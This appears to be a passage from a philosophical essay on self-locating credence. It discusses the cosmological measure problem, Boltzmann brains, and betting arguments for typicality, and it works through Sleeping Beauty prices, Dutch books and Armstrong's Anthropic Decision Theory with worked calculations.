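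Guth and Vanchurin (2011), in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, report that Bousso and three co-authors concluded from paradoxes of this sort that time must end at the cutoff. That would remove the puzzle, since some long sleepers would never wake. Guth and Vanchurin argue that time can go on forever and that the odd probabilities are not a contradiction. Olum (2012), in *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, is more pessimistic. He lists axioms that any measure should obey, including one requiring that your probabilities stay the same if time passes and you learn nothing new. He then describes a toy universe in which no measure obeys them all. Some versions of eternal inflation do have measures that obey the axioms, but he finds those measures unacceptable for other reasons.

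### Judging a measure by simplicity and fit

The measure problem might lead a physicist to conclude that eternal inflation makes no predictions. Dorr and Arntzenius quote Paul Steinhardt, who asks what the point of the theory is in that case, and Max Tegmark, who calls the measure problem "the greatest crisis facing physics today". They think the problem gives us no reason to disbelieve in infinite populations, since we have no right to expect the universe to have a single simplest measure.

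The averaging formula shows why one bad measure doesn't refute a theory. Suppose that, given eternal inflation, the proper-time cutoff has a weight of 0.6 and the scale-factor cutoff a weight of 0.4. Say that the scale-factor cutoff gives our evidence a probability of 0.01, and so does a rival theory of a finite universe. Eternal inflation then gives our evidence a probability of

0.6 × e^(−10^60) + 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.004.

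The failure of one measure lowers the odds of eternal inflation against its rival by a factor of only 2.5. Nearly all of the theory's remaining probability is on the scale-factor cutoff, so your predictions should be close to those you would make if you had never considered the failed measure. The evidence would count heavily against eternal inflation only if *every* simple measure made that evidence vanishingly improbable.

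Dorr and Arntzenius think cosmologists already work this way. When a measure turns out to favour Boltzmann babies, cosmologists look for another simple measure instead of dropping the cosmological model or worrying that they are Boltzmann babies themselves. They aim for a pair of model and measure that makes our observations reasonably probable.

This resembles Srednicki and Hartle's scheme of testing a theory together with a xerographic distribution, but it adds a constraint on priors that their scheme lacked. A measure that put all its weight on observers with exactly our data would fit whatever we saw, but defining it would require writing out the data, so it would be very complicated and have almost no prior probability. The constraint is still loose, because there is no agreed way to score a measure's simplicity. Dorr and Arntzenius also concede that simplicity can't be the only consideration,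 because some simple measures count rocks as observers. They leave open whether the best way of excluding such measures would also justify their finite principle, *proportion*.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) relies more heavily on simplicity. It argues that without some built-in bias we would have to conclude that we are probably Boltzmann brains even if the universe contained none. Under a universal prior, which weights possibilities by their simplicity, observers who knew that their universe was full of Boltzmann brains would still believe they were ordinary, so we would have no reason to judge a model by how many brains it contains. That would undercut the test that De Simone and colleagues apply to measures. But the prior also gives unequal credence to centres with the same evidence, and the bias against deceived centres showed how easily that can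 conflict with the known chance of a coin.

### Is the measure a fact about the universe?

Some cosmologists write as if there were a correct measure. Dorr and Arntzenius quote Tegmark's remark that there is "some correct measure that nature subscribes to", and Andrei Linde's view that the measure becomes part of the theory and that we test both together. If they are right, two possible worlds could match in every particle, field and observer and still differ in their measure, so uncertainty about the measure would be a kind of world uncertainty. The factor P(centre | world) would also come from the world itself, much as the probability of heads comes from a fair coin. You would still be unsure which centre you were, but there would be correct odds, and you could be wrong about them.

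Dorr and Arntzenius find such facts obscure and see no need for them. Suppose someone believes in them and has a prior that favours simple measures. If we remove this person's credences about these facts and keep their credences about physics and their own location, we get a weighted average of the kind Dorr and Arntzenius recommend. It responds to astronomical evidence in exactly the same way as the person's original credences.

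Defenders could compare the measure to objective chance, which many philosophers accept as a fact about the world. On one popular account, the chances are whatever probabilities best combine simplicity with fit to everything that happens. We could similarly define nature's measure as the simple measure that best fits the observer's own characteristics. But then nature's measure would depend on the observer. If I said that nature's measure is the scale-factor measure, my statement would be true, but the same statement would be false if made by a Boltzmann brain whose experiences fit another measure better. The claim is therefore indexical by the test for telling the two uncertainties apart, because a description of the whole universe without "I" would not settle it.

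If the measure is instead part of reasonable belief, the distinction between indexical uncertainty and uncertainty about objective cosmology is unchanged. Two cosmologists could agree on every fact about the universe and still expect different readings from the same telescope. *Realism about the external world* (2026) makes the same point about a person who will have several later copies. From the third-person point of view, there is one copy now and several later, and nothing is left to be uncertain about, so no shared experiment could test the probabilities the person assigns. Treating the measure this way makes the cosmologists' disagreement harder to settle, but I think it is the better answer. The observations that persuade us to abandon the proper-time cutoff are observations of *our* place in the universe, and someone elsewhere could have good reason to keep it.

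### Where the measure problem stands

Physicists still haven't solved the measure problem, according to Janssen's *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026). New proposals continue to appear. *End-of-the-World Branes and Inflationary Predictions for Rocky and Swampy Landscapes* (2024) cites work on an "early-time" measure and a "four-volume cutoff", along with a paper presented in its title as a Bayesian solution. Azhar and colleagues set the problem aside. They state their principles for finite universes and expect them to apply to infinite ones once physicists adopt a measure.

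How much the measure problem matters depends on the question. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) reports that most approaches lead to similar conclusions, but it studies a case in which weighting regions by volume makes a difference. Some models of inflation designed to produce small black holes also produce two unexpected kinds of universe, and whether we should expect to live in one of those depends on how we do this weighting. The paper adds that anyone who rejects such weighting must also give up the argument that inflation was likely to start because rare inflating regions come to dominate the total volume. *Axiverse Lampposts* (2026), a study of hypothetical particles called axions, finds no single best way to estimate how many observers a region would contain, though the general trend of its results hardly depends on the choice. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology*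 (2026) is more critical and lists the measure problem among the reasons to look for an alternative to inflation.

The best-known success of this kind of reasoning is Steven Weinberg's prediction that the energy of empty space would be small but probably not zero, since a much larger value would have prevented galaxies from forming. Dàvila (2026), in *A critical analysis of cosmological typicality and the anthropic principle*, finds Weinberg's reasoning coherent given its assumptions, but argues that its strength depends on his prior over values of that energy and on how he resolved indexical uncertainty.

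## Checking the credences against bets

Observation hasn't settled the disputes about indifference, updating rules and measures, but a bet usually has a definite winner. Bayesians often explain credences through bets. For example, if your credence in rain is 0.7, you should be willing to pay up to £0.70 for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. If people who divided their credence in a particular way won more money, that would seem a reason to divide it that way, even for someone who finds Elga's proof of indifference circular.

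### Hats and biased instruments

Vilenkin (2011) gives an example in *The Principle of Mediocrity*. As you arrive at a meeting of the Royal Society, the organizers put a hat on your head. There are no mirrors, but you can see that 80% of the people around you have white hats and 20% have black ones. To register, you must bet £100 on the colour of your own hat. If everyone assumes they are typical and bets on white, 80% win. If everyone rejects that assumption and tosses a coin, about half win. More information can improve the odds. Suppose 20 of the 100 participants are women, and 15 of those women wear black. If the women bet on black and the men on white, 90 people win.

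Azhar and colleagues add that if the same group attends 20 such meetings and always bets on white, 99.7% of them finish ahead. That figure holds only if the organizers hand out the hats afresh at each meeting. If the same people always got the black hats, 20% of the group would lose every bet until they noticed the pattern.

Azhar and colleagues also work out a toy model in which many observers in the same subjective state measure a constant that has the same value everywhere. Their instruments have random errors with a standard deviation of 1%. Some observers assume that they are typical and use their readings unchanged. Others assume that they are atypical in a way that makes their readings 10% too high on average, so they divide each reading by 1.1. An observer who assumes typicality has a 0.95 probability of getting within 2% of the true value. An observer who divides by 1.1 gets that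 close only if the reading is at least 7.8% too high, which is nearly eight standard deviations and has a probability of 3.1 × 10^−15.

The numbers are deliberately extreme. With an assumed bias of 1%, the second probability would be about 0.84. But any assumed bias lowers the expected fraction of observers who reach the right answer. Azhar and colleagues treat this as their main argument for typicality, since they accept that no observation can test whether we are typical.

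### Whose winnings count

The hat example supports indifference between duplicates less than it seems to. Everyone at the meeting has different memories and a different view of the room, so each person fits some description that nobody else fits. If the woman who arrived last and is thinking about lunch wonders whether her hat is black, she is wondering which possible world is actual. Adlam calls this kind of uncertainty superficial and doesn't object to ordinary statistical reasoning about it.

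Her objection concerns pure cases, such as that of Ben and Cal, who share a state of mind. Suppose each of them can pay *x* for a ticket that gives £1 to whichever of them stays well, who is in fact Cal. They must both make the same decision. To say which decision is best, we need to know how much each one's winnings matter. If Ben's have weight *b* and Cal's have weight *c*, the weighted total is

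*c* × (1 − *x*) − *b* × *x*,

and they break even at *x* = *c* / (*b* + *c*). With equal weights the fair price is 1/2, the credence that indifference recommends. But they might agree that money matters three times as much to the one who stays well and can enjoy it, and then the fair price is 3/4. The price only restates the weights.

A gambler who wants to win as much as possible on an ordinary bet, such as one on a die, still has to find out whether the die is loaded, whereas in a pure case there is nothing left to discover once we have decided whose winnings to count. Adlam therefore compares pure self-locating credences to a "caring measure", a term the philosopher Hilary Greaves used for probability in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Any weights are rational as long as none is negative, since negative weights would lead people to accept bets that all of them were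 certain to lose.

Adlam applies this to bets on whether you are a Boltzmann brain. If you want the highest total winnings for everyone in your state of mind, you should bet that you are one. But a brain would vanish before it could spend the money, so you could reasonably ignore the brains' winnings, and then you should always bet that you are not one.

The best policy in the toy measurement depends on a goal in the same way. If we counted only the rare observers whose readings come out about 10% too high, the best policy would be to divide by 1.1. Nobody has that goal, and Azhar and colleagues can say that a rule for scientists in general should count every scientist equally. Adlam considers a similar reply and answers that it should conclude only that, if you care equally about everyone in your state of mind, you should act as though you are typical. That seems fair, because the calculation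 gives a community a good reason to adopt the rule, but it gives a single member a reason to believe she is typical only if she already thinks she is equally likely to be any member.

### The price of Beauty's ticket

Sleeping Beauty's bets depend on a similar choice. A bookie offers her a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed heads, and she wants to know what price *x* would let her break even over many experiments. If he sells her a ticket at every awakening, she buys one after heads and two after tails, so her expected gain is

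1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × 2*x* = 1/2 − 3*x*/2,

which is zero when *x* = 1/3. Now suppose he makes the same offer each time but cancels any sale made on a Tuesday, so that one ticket counts per experiment. Her expected gain is then 1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x*, and the fair price is 1/2. The coin, the awakenings and her evidence are the same in both arrangements, which differ only in how they add up the results.

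Counting Beauty's correct guesses instead of her winnings doesn't settle what her credence should be. Abramowitz (2025) points out in *Sleeping Kelly* that if she always guesses heads, she is right about a third of the times she is asked, but in half of the experiments. Barlow notes that it is hard to connect such long-run results precisely with her credences.

Zhang (2026) argues in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* that we should count experiments rather than awakenings. In a game that pays 1 for heads and 2 for tails, a third of the winnings come from heads, but nobody infers that heads has a probability of 1/3. A thirder would reply that awakenings are unlike winnings, because someone at each awakening is wondering how the coin landed.

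We can't infer her credence from her price either, because the price also depends on her decision theory. Under causal decision theory, she considers only what this purchase will cause. Under evidential decision theory, she also treats the purchase as evidence that she buys a ticket on the other day, when she is in the same state of mind. The table gives the highest price she would pay.

| Credence in heads on waking | Decision theory | Every sale counts | Only Monday's sale counts |
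|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Causal | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | Evidential | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | Causal | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | Evidential | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| **Break-even price** | | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A thirder who reasons causally and a halfer who reasons evidentially pay the same prices for bets, and both break even. The thirder doubles the weight of tails because tails leads to two awakenings, and the halfer gets the same effect by counting the two purchases made if the coin lands tails.

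### Sure losses

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes one that Christopher Hitchcock constructed against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At each awakening, she accepts a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A halfer who reasons causally considers each of these bets fair. After heads she loses 15 and wins 10, and after tails she wins 15 and loses 10 twice, so she loses 5 either way.

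A halfer who uses evidential decision theory refuses the second bet, because she expects to win 10 after heads but lose 20 after tails. Rachael Briggs proved that this halfer is safe from Dutch books, and so is a thirder who uses causal decision theory, but the proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every awakening.

Conitzer drops that assumption. In his example, Beauty always wakes on both days. One coin makes Monday's room white or black, and another makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. When she sees white, halfers and thirders agree that the second coin landed "opposite" with probability 2/3. Before the experiment, a bookie sells her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. In every white or black room, he offers another that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin landed "opposite". Under causal decision theory she refuses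 this one, since its expected payout is 22. Under evidential decision theory, accepting in a white room is a sign that she also accepts in a black one, so she expects to win 9 twice if the coin landed "opposite" and to lose 24 otherwise:

2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4.

She accepts, and however the coins land, she loses 2 overall. So evidential decision theory doesn't reliably protect halfers.

This favours the thirder who reasons causally, as does a result in Conitzer (2015), *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* Conitzer proves that this thirder always gets the highest expected total when the payoff is a sum of separate amounts for each awakening and her actions don't affect later awakenings. A halfer who reasons causally sometimes gets less. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a related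 result from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, that the best policy Beauty could choose in advance is always compatible with thirding and causal decision theory.

Conitzer doesn't think this proves that the credence of 1/3 is correct, because a mistaken belief can earn more than a true one. In one of his games, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she does so once, nothing if she does so twice, and $100 if she does so three times. Suppose she is sure that she presses the same button on the other two occasions. Whether that button is Left or Right, pressing Right now earns her $100 more than pressing Left. If she reasons causally, she therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, when she could have had $200 by always pressing Left.

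Now suppose they play this game only if a biased coin with a 99% chance of heads lands heads. If it lands tails, she gets $100 each time she presses Left. With the correct credence of 99% in heads, she still presses Right, and her expected payout is $99. If she mistakenly assigns heads a credence of 1%, she presses Left, and her expected payout is $201.

Abramowitz objects that most betting arguments also assume that Beauty should maximize expected winnings, which would have her stake everything on tails at each awakening and eventually go bankrupt. He has her maximize the long-run growth of her wealth instead, by staking a fraction *f* of it on tails at even odds whenever she wakes. Counting by experiments, with a probability of 1/2, she maximizes

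1/2 × log(1 − *f*) + 1/2 × 2 log(1 + *f*).

If she counts by awakenings, with a probability of 1/3 for heads, she maximizes 1/3 × log(1 − *f*) + 2/3 × log(1 + *f*). The first expression is 3/2 times the second, so both are greatest at *f* = 1/3, and we can't tell from her stake how she counts. But if she uses 1/2 at each awakening and counts only one of the two bets after tails, a bookie can make a Dutch book against her.

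### Choosing without indexical probabilities

If the best bet depends on how we add up outcomes, we could specify how to add them up and leave credences about location out of the calculation. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2011) does this. An agent who follows Anthropic Decision Theory uses only the ordinary probabilities of possible worlds, her preferences, and the links between her decision and those of others like her. Armstrong calls such a link self-confirming if it is true whenever everyone involved believes it. "We will all decide alike" is self-confirming for exact copies. The agent accepts self-confirming links with anyone who would also accept them, then picks the policy with the highest expected value.

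Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates one person, who is equally likely to be Sleeping Beauty or Snow White. If it lands tails, the machine creates both. They have identical experiences, and each can pay *x* for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails. The table shows what the policy of buying is worth to Sleeping Beauty, depending on what she cares about.

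| World | Probability | Everyone's total | Everyone's average | Selfish, "physical" | Selfish, "psychological" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2*x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| **Highest price worth paying** | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

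A total altruist pays up to 2/3, which is the credence in tails under Self-Indication, and an average altruist pays up to 1/2, the credence under Self-Sampling. A selfish person's bet depends on what she means by "me". A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty doesn't care what happens in a world where only Snow White exists. A psychologically selfish one regards whoever exists after heads as herself, but after tails she cares about only one of the two people.

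An average altruist also has an equivalent of the reference class. If she cares about *k* other people who exist however the coin lands, her highest price becomes

(2 + 2*k*) / (4 + 3*k*).

This is 1/2 when *k* is 0, about 0.65 when *k* is 10, and close to 2/3 when *k* is very large. Self-Sampling gives the same credences in tails if those *k* people belong to the reference class, so the choice of whom to care about affects the bets in the same way that the choice of whom to count as an observer affects the credences.

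Armstrong uses this approach to explain away two paradoxes. If the Presumptuous Philosopher is a total altruist, he should accept enormous odds on the larger universe, because an enormous number of philosophers there make the same bet and all benefit from winning. Armstrong says a selfish philosopher should bet at even odds, but according to the table, that is true only of psychological selfishness.

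In the Doomsday case, an average altruist chooses between a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives for a long time and one that pays £1 on an unrelated event with the same probability. If that probability is 1/2 and survival would make the total population a thousand times larger, the unrelated coupon is worth about 500 times as much to her, because the survival coupon pays only when the £1 is averaged over a thousand times as many people. She thinks extinction is no more likely than she did before, even though her choice looks like fear of it.

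### Prediction, evidence and self-interest

The same method reproduces the disagreement about the patient who might be Ada in U1 or Ben or Cal in U2. Suppose each of the three can buy insurance that pays £1 for a heart attack. A total altruist breaks even when

1/3 × (1 − *x*) + 2/3 × (1 − 2*x*) = 0,

so she pays up to 3/5. For an average altruist, U2 is worth 1/2 − *x* instead of 1 − 2*x*, and she pays up to 2/3. These are the two probabilities that rival rules gave for a heart attack. Anthropic Decision Theory therefore lets the two physicists agree about the universe and differ only over whose losses to add up. But the patient may simply want to know how likely she is to fall ill, and the theory has no answer to that. Armstrong intends this, and argues that probability is the wrong tool for such cases.

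In Dorr and Arntzenius's case of the cosmological parameter, a reading of 34.31 is 50 times as common on one theory as on another. Suppose the two theories are equally plausible and imply the same enormous population, and everyone who gets that reading can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the first theory is true. A total altruist should pay up to 50/51 of a pound, which matches the credence that ordinary conditionalization on "I got this reading" gives. So should someone who cares about the average outcome for the whole population. But someone who cares only about the average outcome for people with this reading should pay at most half a pound, which matches her credence before the experiment. It is hard to accept that the strength of the evidence for a theory depends on which strangers a scientist cares about. Armstrong could say that only the bets depend on this, but then his theory doesn't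 determine what the evidence supports, and physicists still need a rule for that.

An infinite universe is a problem here too. Armstrong says the theory works with infinitely many observers if there are limits on how good or bad an outcome can be. A total altruist sets no such limit, and her sums would be infinite.

Selfish people are the hardest case, because the theory can't be applied to them until "self" is defined, and the two definitions in the table lead to different prices. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept. Conitzer considers a Beauty for whom the problem doesn't arise, because she gets her winnings immediately, in chocolate, and cares only about the present awakening. He thinks her actions would unambiguously match her beliefs, but he doubts that such an example could teach us much more than the original problem. For a ticket worth a bar of chocolate if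 the coin landed heads, she would pay up to half a bar if she were a halfer and a third of a bar if she were a thirder. Because she doesn't care how much chocolate she gets at other awakenings, a tally of wins and losses over many of them would give her no reason to change her price.
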